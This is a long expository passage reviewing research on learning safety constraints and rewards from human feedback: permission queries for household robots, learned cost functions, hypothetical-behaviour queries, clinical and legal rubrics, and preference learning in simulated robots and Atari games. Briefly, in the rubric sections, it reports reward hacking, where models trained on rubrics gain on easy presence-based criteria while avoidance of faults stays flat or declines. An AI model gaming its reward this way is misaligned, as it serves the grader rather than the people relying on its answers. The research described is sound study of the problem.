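The 2018 algorithm improves on a safe route the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no such route. The robot asks whether it may change one feature at a time until it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, given its estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change.

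Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both go through a closed door, then one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the user will let it open the door, and a 60% chance each for crossing the carpet and moving the box. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. Asking about the carpet and box before the door takes 2.24, even though the user is more likely to agree to them.

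The algorithm scores each question by how far it should advance both possible proofs. To show that a safe route exists, the robot needs at least one permission in every smallest set of features that could block all the routes. Here those sets are the door by itself, and the carpet together with the box. To show that no safe route exists, it needs a refusal on each of the two routes. The score is

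(chance of permission × share of blocking sets with this feature) + (chance of refusal × share of routes with this feature).

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the carpet scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

This rule can ask more questions than necessary when a safe route is unlikely. If the chance of permission is 90% for the door and 10% each for the carpet and the box, the rule still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the carpet and then the box needs only 2.09, because both are usually refused, which rules out every safe route. A more complex rule, which estimates how many questions remain after each answer, gets this case right.

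In simulated grids with up to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule took. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger grid with 40 carpets, where they could no longer compute the best strategy.

These methods depend on a list of features that the designer supplies and the user understands. If the cat isn't on the list, the robot won't ask about it, and the default of leaving things alone won't protect it either. The user also has to answer yes or no for each feature, but might want to allow an open door only if the robot closes it afterwards. The 2018 paper shows how to add such conditions, but each one increases the number of possible questions.

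### Learning a cost function from safety labels

People can recognise some dangers without being able to define them, as a driver may with an aggressive lane change. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use examples like this to argue for learning the cost function from feedback. They assume that the designer can write the reward, such as one for a short journey time, and knows the limit on cost, but can't say which situations should count towards that cost.

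In Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator sees a complete run and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A segment can be a single step or the entire run. Longer segments require fewer labels, but the labels don't show which moment was unsafe.

The natural way to fit a cost function would be to multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. Over hundreds of steps the product shrinks almost to zero and training breaks down. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and estimates the probability that a state s is safe as

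(appearances of s in safe segments) / (all appearances of s in labelled segments).

The algorithm counts a state as unsafe if less than half of the segments containing it are safe. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so for such a state the share is 0%. But the algorithm can also count a harmless state as unsafe if it often appears in the same segments as an unsafe one. Suppose a household robot passes through the hallway on every run and then dirties a carpet on 70 runs out of 100. Only 30% of the runs that include the hallway are safe, so the algorithm counts the hallway as unsafe.

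All the errors therefore make the robot more cautious than it needs to be. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost, assuming that the evaluator labels every segment correctly and that the labelled runs include every state. The excess caution may persist, because a robot that avoids the hallway never collects the runs that would show it is safe. Treating a dangerous state as safe is a mistake that tends to get corrected, since the robot keeps visiting the state and the evaluator keeps seeing it.

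To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. The number of queries falls as training goes on, without a preset schedule. Choosing runs this way worked better than choosing them at random or by the model's uncertainty.

The table gives results for four of the eleven benchmark tasks. In the first, a simple robot must circle without crossing two boundary lines. In the second, a running robot must stay below a speed limit. In the last two, a robot must avoid obstacles while it moves to a goal or pushes a block to one. For the first two tasks, the harm columns give the share of steps that broke the rule. For the last two, they give the total cost per run.

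| Task | Return, true cost known | Harm, true cost known | Return, RLSF | Harm, RLSF | Labels used by RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% | About 890 |
| Running | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% | About 4,100 |
| Reaching a goal (limit 40) | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 | About 7.9 million |
| Pushing a block (limit 35) | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 | About 6.4 million |

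RLSF came close to the known cost in the goal task but fell well short of it in the block task. This comparison favors the known cost, because its figures come from the best of six runs, while those for RLSF are averages over six. RLSF did better overall than an existing method and the researchers' own variant of it, both of which received a label for every run the agent produced.

The last column follows from the number of runs shown and the length of the segments. For circling and running, one label covered a whole run, and a person could supply 890 labels in a few days. The obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues asked for a label on every step. At one label per second without breaks, 7.9 million labels would take about three months. A person watching a video could mark the bad stretches much faster, but it is still discouraging that the brief,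 sudden dangers a safety constraint most needs to catch require the most labels. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels in these experiments, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would make errors.

The RLSF experiments also included three simulated driving scenarios, one of which involved overtaking against oncoming traffic. RLSF broke the safety rules about as rarely as an agent given the true cost function, and far less often than one trained on the reward alone. The reward already subtracted 100 points for a collision, but the cost function also covered speeding and driving too close to other cars, which the reward left out. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of using a constraint from the benefit of telling the agent about more dangers.

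A separate cost function can also be reused to train a different robot. Chirra and colleagues took the cost learned with the simple robot and used it to train a four-legged one, without further labels. In the circling task, the four-legged robot got a return of 2.0 and broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with a return of 2.7 and 0.63% of steps when it trained on the true cost. For this to work, the researchers had to leave facts about the first robot's body out of the cost function.

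Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, applies the same separation to language models by asking people one question about helpfulness and another about harm. Suppose one reply explains how to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas, and another warns against mixing them. A person who must say which reply is better has to weigh help against harm, and her answer doesn't show how much weight she gave each. With two questions, she can call the first reply both more helpful and more harmful, and the designer can then set a limit on harm.

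### Choosing the form of the answer

Labels and permissions are only two of the ways a person can teach a robot about side effects. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose among several forms of feedback: approval of an action, a correction, a demonstration, a choice between two actions, or the direction of the user's gaze. In some forms, the user also says how severe the damage is. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It picks the form that should teach it most, taking into account how much effort each form demands and how likely the user is to respond.

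In the simulations, corrections alone taught the robot to avoid damage with the fewest queries, but they require someone to watch it constantly. Asking a person to choose the safer of two actions worked less well alone, partly because the person must pick one even when both are unsafe, and the robot then treats the chosen action as acceptable. Demonstrations helped more before corrections in a box-pushing task, but more after them in a task with vases. The adaptive method matched or beat the alternatives in all four tasks, which suggests that designers needn't work out the best order in advance.

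The robot needed extra effort to avoid damage. In a simulated city where it couldn't avoid all the grass, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew the true penalties. Whenever the simulated users answered, they answered accurately, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in a user study.

### Judging danger before it happens

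A label on a crash comes too late if the robot has really crashed. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose asking about behaviour that hasn't happened. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, using data from random exploration. It then generates imaginary runs, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of run:

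- runs about which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which can expose behaviour the model wrongly favours
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- runs unlike any the person has labelled before

The main safety test used a simple map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent started in the corner far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods queried people only about places the agent had visited, so they never learned to recognise the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap.

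The queries also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The model had learned from its early data to predict high rewards for moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal. ReQueST generated imaginary states in the far corner because their predicted rewards were so high, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that ordinary exploration would miss the danger. On the map, they also wrote the movement model by hand and let a query place the agent anywhere in one step. When the agents were tested from the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Asking about random points on the map also taught the reward model where the trap was, but took more queries. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to ask about any location.

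In a car-racing game where the agent sees only images, the queries had to stay close to realistic driving because less realistic ones produced images nobody could interpret. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward hurt results the most in this game, because the car rarely left the road in the other data.

ReQueST moves the risk to an earlier stage without removing it, because someone has to collect data for the environment model, and random exploration can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues reply that designers can reuse one model for many tasks, and that they could use safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random exploration. However, a model trained only on safe demonstrations is unlikely to realistically simulate a hazard missing from its data, such as a fire.

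The method also produces a penalty rather than a constraint. The researchers assigned −10 to an unsafe step and 1 to a good step on the map, but −1 and 10 in the racing game, so that the penalty wouldn't keep the car from driving. The simulated user's labels identified which steps were unsafe, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty. To impose a constraint instead, a designer could use the same labels in a cost function with a limit.

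### Rare dangers, averages and known limits

Suppose a robot starts a fire on one day in 10,000, and a person labels 1,000 of its days. She has less than a 10% chance of seeing a fire. If she sees none, nothing in her labels would lead a learned cost function to treat the behaviour that causes fires as unsafe. Having her label imaginary runs can help if the model that generates them can depict a fire. Alternatively, the robot can leave the stove alone until the user gives it permission, which doesn't require anyone to see a fire. This only works if the stove is on the list of things that need permission, but a designer can list the things in a kitchen more easily than the ways they could go wrong.

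The Lagrange multiplier also works less well when fires are rare, even if the cost function is perfect. If the algorithm updates the multiplier after every 1,000 simulated days, about nine updates in ten will follow a period without a fire. The measured cost is then zero, so the multiplier falls. The tenth update has to raise it enough to offset the other nine, which makes training erratic. If the designer knows how fires start, she can simulate them more often than they would really occur and correct for the difference.

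A limit on average cost can also treat frequent minor harms and rare severe ones as equally acceptable. Suppose a scratched floor costs 1, a fire costs 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 per day. A robot that scratches the floor every day meets the limit, and so does one that never scratches anything but starts a fire every 1,000 days. RLSF's costs are only 0 or 1, so it would count a scratch and a fire the same. Zhao notes that in medicine, a limit on expected cost may not be enough if a rare violation is severe, and suggests that hospitals may also need direct blocks on particular actions and clinicians with the authority to overrule the system.

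Giving fires their own cost function, with a much lower limit, solves the problem in theory, but even a limit of zero doesn't guarantee zero fires. In the circling task, the limit was zero, but agents trained with RLSF still broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, or nine or ten times in a 500-step run. Even the best agent with the true cost broke it about twice per run. Zhang and colleagues' planner guarantees compliance by excluding every forbidden state before the robot moves. This requires a complete and accurate model of the house, and their exact method becomes impractical in large environments.

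The remaining objection is that a designer who knows a limit can write it down. Roy and colleagues' limits on lava and energy did not require querying anyone. In the circling task, the true cost function is a single line of code that checks whether the robot has crossed a boundary, and RLSF needed about 890 labels to learn a worse version of it. Researchers choose such tasks because they need a known answer to measure against, so these experiments show that labels can recover a rule somebody had already written. Chirra and colleagues motivate their work with dangers that are hard to define, but they also used a formula based on speed, position and distance in their driving scenarios.

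Real people supplied the answers for only one task in these robot and driving studies, an Atari game for which Anand and Saisubramanian used recorded demonstrations and eye movements of human players. The studies therefore do not show how often people would point out a danger that the designer had missed.

The boxes provide a better reason to ask. A designer can write a rule that the robot must not move anything fragile, but however carefully she writes it, the robot won't learn from it what this user keeps in the first box. The user knows and can answer in a word. Zhang and colleagues' method already divides the work this way. The designer or user states in advance what the robot may and may not change, and the robot asks only about the rest.

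## Capturing expert judgement

An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before any monitor shows it, yet be unable to say what she saw. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. An expert can recognise something in a case but can't state it as a rule that a designer could turn into a reward.

Comparing cases can draw out tacit knowledge because experts can use that knowledge without having to explain it. A nurse can say which of two courses of treatment went better without naming her criteria, weighting them or scoring every case on a consistent scale. A learning algorithm then looks for whatever distinguishes the cases she preferred, but it can only find what the data contain. If she reacts to the colour of a patient's skin and the records leave that out, the reward model will attribute her choices to something else, just as a model with no term for cats attributed the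 user's refusals to the carpet.

Comfort is another quality without a known formula. Wearers of a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the legs, can feel which way of walking suits them better, and Tucker and colleagues used these preferences to tune the gait. Nobody can correct wearers about their own comfort, but doctors and lawyers can be wrong about what helps a patient or a client, so a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes.

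### Judgements that doctors have already written down

Because experts' time is expensive, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, looked for preferences in text that doctors had already written for another purpose. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, which intensive care doctors treat with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Hand-written reward functions for this task usually count deaths or track a few measurements. But two patients who both survive may have had very different hospital stays, and the doctor's discharge summary describes the difference.

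The researchers took 25,370 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital and had a language model read the discharge summaries. It scored each patient's course from 1 to 5:

1. died after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed
2. died after a long or largely irreversible illness
3. survived with severe, unresolved complications
4. survived with a partial recovery
5. survived with a good recovery

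The model also gave each summary a relevance rating, from 0 to 1, for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers treated the patient with the higher score in each pair as preferred and fitted a reward model to these pairs with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Each pair's weight is the gap between the two scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. For example, if one patient has a score of 5 and a relevance of 0.9, and the other has a score of 3 and a relevance of 0.5, the pair's weight is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

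No clinician answered a query to produce the training data. Three clinicians scored 150 summaries as a check, and the language model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The table shows how strongly patients' total reward correlated with three outcomes, for the learned reward and for three written rewards of the kind researchers commonly use. A good reward should have high correlations in the first two columns and a strongly negative one in the third.

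| Reward | Days without organ support | Recovery at discharge | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.57 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.64 |
| Organ failure and blood lactate | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.63 |
| Early-warning score from vital signs | 0.22 | 0.41 | −0.48 |

The learned reward tracks recovery better and death slightly worse than the reward for survival alone. But none of the written rewards had a term for recovery. A designer could have added points for each day without organ support, but Tan and colleagues didn't test such a reward. Their results show that the usual written rewards leave out recovery, but don't show that a written reward couldn't include it.

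The researchers also trained a treatment policy on each reward. They couldn't try the policies on patients, so they measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations and checked whether patients fared worse when the distance was larger. Compared with distance from the survival reward's policy, distance from the learned reward's policy was linked about as strongly to death and more strongly to slow recovery. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

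Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations and don't show that following the policy would help anyone. The association between distance from the policy and heavier treatment is also nearly automatic. The policy recommends little treatment for less severely ill patients, so the doctors who differ from it most will tend to be those who gave high doses.

This method uses judgements that doctors had stated case by case but nobody had turned into a formula, so it doesn't capture tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The researchers then defined what counted as better with a five-point scale, parts of which are debatable. It ranks a rapid, possibly avoidable death below a slow, unavoidable one, which may be a sensible way to judge the treatment but isn't obviously what patients would prefer. The pairs also compare different patients, and a discharge summary can describe complications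 that arose after the 72 hours of data given to the reward model.

### Experts as authors of criteria

Researchers training language models have moved from asking people which of two answers is better towards asking for a rubric, partly because a preference doesn't show what the person liked about the answer. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe. If people have often preferred answers that contained lists, the reward model may learn to reward lists, and the student may get a superficial outline.

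Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no verifiable reward. A program can check a sum or run a unit test, but it can't check whether medical advice is sound. With a rubric, a second language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes rubrics for a single question from constitutions, general principles that apply to every question.

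Suppose somebody writes that their father has had pressure in his chest for an hour, and asks whether to wait until morning. A doctor might write the rubric below. One model gives a short answer saying to call an ambulance now because this could be a heart attack. Another gives a long, helpful answer but adds that they could wait if the pain eases.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
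|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to call an ambulance now | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mention of a possible heart attack | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Warning against driving to hospital | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Instructions for the wait | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggestion to wait if the pain eases | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | | 14 | 14 |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, use a common scoring rule:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / (total of all positive points),

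with any result below 0 raised to 0. Here the positive points add up to 20, so both answers score 14/20 = 0.70. Few doctors would call them equally good. The doctor who wrote the rubric gave the suggestion to wait a substantial penalty, but two useful details earn it back. Raising negative scores to 0 hides differences too: an answer that did nothing except suggest waiting would score the same as a blank page.

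HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers, uses criteria of this type. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), classes it among the most fine-grained rubrics, in which a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, used rubrics to train models. It generated the criteria from reference answers, so nobody had to write a rubric by hand for every question, and sorted them into mandatory, important, bonus and penalty items. The reward was either a weighted sum of the verdicts on each criterion or a single rating from a judge that had read the whole rubric.

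Automatically generated rubrics can lack the expertise they were meant to convey. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics concentrated on features such as format and length, and neglected whether a task was feasible or safe. In another study they cite, GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with a carelessly generated one.

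### The same lawyers, asked both ways

Experts who write or apply a rubric have to put their judgement into words, which is hard when the knowledge behind it is tacit. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests how much this matters. Language models wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 scores with a rubric and made 1,530 comparisons between pairs of answers.

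The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150. A correlation of 1 means the order is right, and random ordering would average 0. With three answers to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.5, so ranking the answers perfectly in four tasks out of five and making one such swap in the fifth would average 0.9.

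A single comparison favoured the better answer only 66.9% of the time, so the high correlation depends on pooling many comparisons. There were about as many rubric scores, but pooling them helped much less.

The researchers built the correct order into this test. A lawyer comparing two answers can respond to general sloppiness in the weaker one, whether or not it would matter to a client. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because the same pool of lawyers made the judgements on the same tasks.

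*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls this the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only when the aim is to rank answers by quality. It also cites a study of American law exams in which a language model that compared answers using the rubric did no better than one that scored each answer separately.

A Polish case in the same review shows what a rubric can miss. Researchers gave a language model the official criteria for a legal exam and the correct legal analysis, then had it grade three judgments written by other models. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

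Many rubrics reward what an answer contains but seldom penalise its faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the total weight in the criteria it studied rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or for facts the judge had to verify. In training, models improved a lot on the first group of criteria, while their results on the second stayed flat or fell. The imbalance in weight may arise because experts find it easier to list what a good answer should mention than to foresee every way an answer could go wrong. An expert who reads a bad answer, however, may spot the error at once.

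### Learning the criteria from comparisons

If experts are better at comparing than at writing criteria, a system can learn the criteria from their comparisons. Lv, Zhou and colleagues did this for long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). They collected over 5,000 questions, each with two reports, and recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to say which report was better overall. The researchers had already removed reports with evident errors, so the experts faced close choices. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided.

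The researchers then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question. A judge rates both reports on every criterion, and the total for a report is

S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is a criterion's weight and v is the rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rubric writer earns +1 if the experts' choice gets the higher total and −1 otherwise. It also earns reward for rubrics that another language model considers coherent and complete, and loses a point for a badly formatted one.

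Suppose a rubric has two criteria, breadth of evidence and clear conclusions. The report the experts preferred scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the other report scores 0.7 and 0.4. With weights of 3 and 1, the totals are 0.675 and 0.625, so the rubric gets a reward of +1. With weights of 5 and 1, both totals are 0.65, and the rubric gets −1. The model therefore learns both criteria and weights without experts having to state either.

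On new pairs, the learned rubrics matched the experts' choice more reliably than general-purpose rubrics or ones that a language model wrote without this training. They were also a better reward for training systems to write reports, although language models did the grading in that test.

A rubric can earn +1 for a bad reason. If the experts prefer a report for its careful reasoning and it is also longer, a criterion that favours length will rank the two reports correctly. The second language model's rating offers some protection, but Lv and colleagues didn't audit the individual criteria. Having experts read the rubrics would be a natural next step, and being able to do so is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, whose criteria can't be read.

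The method also requires a lot of expert work at the start. Three judgements on each of 5,000 pairs make at least 15,000 judgements, or more than 900 per expert, and each requires reading two long reports. Lv and colleagues argue that this work is needed only once, because the rubric writer can then handle new questions without further help.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) needs far fewer comparisons, at least for images. Given a pair of images, a model that can interpret them proposes five explanations for why people preferred one. It then judges the pair again using each explanation. If an explanation doesn't lead it to the same choice people made, the system revises or discards that explanation. A language model then merges the remaining explanations into one rubric. With this rubric, three judges agreed with human choices 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often, depending on the judge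 and the test.

The researchers conclude that the judges already knew what people like but lacked a stable way to apply it. That is plausible, since the gains needed so little data. But the check is weak, because an explanation passes if it leads back to the known answer for the same pair, and a false explanation can do that too.

### What a total hides

The two answers about chest pain scored 0.70 for very different reasons. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that adding up points discards this kind of information. They borrow a method from educational testing, where some exam questions reveal more about a student than others. The probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

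P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which half of all answers meet the criterion, and the discrimination aⱼ is how sharply the probability rises around that point. The reward is the quality z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given that most answers are close to average.

In a simpler version, answers are either good or poor, and both are equally common. Suppose 95% of good answers and 50% of poor ones advise calling an ambulance, while 80% of good answers and 75% of poor ones use plain language. If each criterion is worth 5 points, an answer that advises calling an ambulance but uses difficult language gets the same score as a plainly worded answer without that advice. By Bayes' rule, however, the first has a 60% chance of being good, and the second has a 10% chance.

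In the full method, a neural network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording, and the system keeps updating these predictions during training. Across four sets of medical, scientific and general questions, a small language model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on summed points. On the hardest medical and scientific criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points. The method can also pick out the most informative criteria, and with only half of all the criteria judged, it did nearly as well as training on summed points with all of them judged.

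These gains are modest, and each comparison uses one training run per method. Success was also measured by the share of rubric criteria met, so the results don't show that experts would prefer the answers.

The method assumes that every criterion reflects one underlying quality, and that the criteria are independent of each other once this quality is known. Medical rubrics often combine aims that conflict, such as thoroughness and plain language. A more serious problem is that a criterion's importance can differ from its usefulness as evidence of general quality. If good and poor answers recommend a dangerous dose equally often, the verdict on the dose is no evidence of general quality and barely affects the reward, although the dose matters most to the patient. Rubric points have their faults, but they do record how much the expert thinks each criterion should count.

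*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes another remedy, which keeps the expert's sense of what is unacceptable. Its rubrics group criteria into dimensions, each with a failure clause that names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the whole dimension scores zero. If the suggestion to wait cancelled the 8 points for calling an ambulance, instead of incurring the penalty of 6, the long answer would fall to 12 points and score below the short one. But the dimension scores are still added together, so the long answer could draw level again if two more points were available for other useful details.

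### Numbers in words

One sceptical view is that rubrics bring back hand-written reward functions, now written in sentences. Shan and Shao's formula for the rubric reward supports this view, because it is a weighted sum of scores for each criterion, like the sum of minutes and soiled carpets, and someone has to choose the weights.

Those weights set trade-offs between the qualities of an answer, and experts are not especially good at choosing them. In the chest pain rubric, the long answer beats the short one if the penalty for suggesting a wait is 5, and loses if it is 7. Like most designers of written rewards, a doctor who chose 6 probably never worked out the trade-off she was making.

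*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that a rubric with unspecified weights may not favour either of two answers when one is better on some criteria and worse on others. Anyone who picks weights to choose between them is adding a premise that the rubric's author never stated. Equal weights are also an added premise, and they would favour the long answer, which does better on two criteria and worse on one. The cautious alternative is to name a winner only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which leaves this pair undecided.

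Experts' weights are sometimes easy to recover. Rao and Callison-Burch had 1,240 student answers to chemistry exam questions, with the verdict on each criterion and the total mark but no weights. They estimated the weights by regression, and most were close to whole numbers. On three of the four questions, the weighted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. The graders had evidently been adding up points, so a sum captured their judgement almost completely. The lawyers' rubric scores suggest that this doesn't hold for work that experts judge without a marking scheme in mind.

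The sceptical view is right that rubrics don't solve the problem of weighting the terms, but it is wrong about the terms themselves, because rubrics greatly widen the range that a written reward can include. A numeric reward needs code to compute each term, and nobody can write a formula for whether an answer warns against driving in words a frightened person would follow. A language model can judge this from a one-sentence instruction.

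The scoring also doesn't have to be a sum. A rubric can include a failure clause, or a judge can read the whole rubric and give a single rating. Because the judge sees the complete answer, a rubric can also include rules that depend on what came earlier in it, such as never contradicting a previous warning. But it can't limit how often something happens across many answers, since the judge grades one answer at a time.

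### Must every rubric miss something?

A stronger objection is that any finite list of criteria must miss some preference. Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this. For any finite set of criteria that each give a number to every question-answer pair, there is some true reward R that varies between answers but has zero correlation with every weighted sum of the criteria. The best prediction of R from such a sum is no better than always guessing the average.

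The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of possible scoring functions. A finite number of criteria span only a finite number of dimensions. If the space has more dimensions than that, some direction is at right angles to every criterion, and R can be any reward that points in that direction.

For example, suppose a rubric's only criteria are detail and brevity, and all four combinations of meeting or missing them are equally common. A reader gives +1 to answers that meet exactly one criterion and −1 to the rest. Half of the detailed answers get +1, and so do half of the answers without detail, so detail doesn't correlate with the reader's reward. Neither does brevity, nor any weighted sum of the two. The same pattern occurs with the robot that should heat exactly one of two rooms. But the rubric includes every criterion the reader uses, so a judge who applied the rule "exactly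 one of the two" to those criteria would predict the reader's reward perfectly.

The theorem therefore depends on several assumptions:

- The same criteria and weights apply to every question.
- The score is a weighted sum, plus a constant.
- There are enough different questions and answers for some reward to escape the criteria, which in practice there always are.

The theorem also proves only that some reward exists that a fixed rubric misses. It doesn't show that anyone holds such a preference, or that a rubric for chest pain is likely to miss what cardiologists care about. Gupta and colleagues describe their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how well such criteria perform in practice. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed rubric's chance of matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more varied, but the theorem doesn't support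 this claim because its proof involves no probabilities over rewards.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that criteria should adapt to each question, and their method has a language model write new ones every time. This is sensible, because a criterion about emergency care doesn't help grade a poem. But the theorem still applies, because once the system is fixed, it gives each pair of question and answer a single score. That score can serve as the theorem's only criterion, so some reward is uncorrelated with it. The same is true of a neural network trained on a million comparisons. Since the theorem applies to every fixed way of scoring, it is no reason to prefer queries to rubrics.

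A designer can test whether a rubric misses something experts care about by collecting pairs of answers that the rubric scores equally and asking experts which answer in each pair is better. If the experts consistently agree, the rubric has left out something they can see, and their reasons may suggest a new criterion. If they can't explain their choice, the comparison is still worth keeping as training data.

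## Where querying has done better than a written reward

Suppose a designer's reward for the household robot subtracts 1 point per minute but has no penalty for dirtying the carpet. One robot trains on this reward and crosses the carpet in two minutes. Another trains on the user's answers and takes the five-minute detour. The first robot scores higher on the written reward, −2 points against −5, but the user would choose the second because they mind the dirt.

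Scoring agents by the written reward favours the agent trained on it, which can lose only if its training failed to find the highest-scoring behaviour. Having people judge the finished behaviour similarly favours the agent trained by querying, especially when the judges are the people who answered the queries. Some studies use a separate measure, such as the share of safe landings. This is usually fairer, although the researchers still have to choose the measure.

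### Simulated robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their query loop on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent during training and used it to measure performance, so they hoped only to come close to an agent trained on the reward itself. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. In parallel experiments, a program answered the queries by always choosing the clip with the higher hidden reward. These synthetic answers save the cost of contractors, but they can't show that people convey something the written reward lacks, because the program computes them entirely from that reward.

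Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots. With 700 answers per task, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden reward. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than synthetic ones, and at worst half as efficient. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the hidden reward. A program supplied those answers, so the gain can't reflect extra knowledge. The learned reward was probably easier to learn from.

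On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly beat synthetic ones. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this helped it learn. The written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage of human answers therefore came from a phrase in the designers' instructions rather than from something people had noticed themselves.

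The researchers also used seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers for each. Training on synthetic answers matched or nearly matched training on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, but never did in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers mostly worked about as well as synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

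In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on people's answers beat one trained on the game score with the same family of learning algorithms. An agent that drives at random seldom passes another car, so it rarely learns what earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards passing. However, the results were only comparable to those that another algorithm, DQN, had achieved from the score alone, so a better learning algorithm could replace the human feedback here. Each result with human answers also comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

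In the last part of the study, Christiano and colleagues chose behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 answers that took less than an hour to give. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars. The researchers answered the queries themselves and judged the results by eye.

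A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to define in numbers. The example shows that querying can work when there is no written reward to start from. But the paper doesn't compare the result with an agent trained on a handwritten backflip reward, so it doesn't show that a designer who spent the same hour writing one would have done worse.

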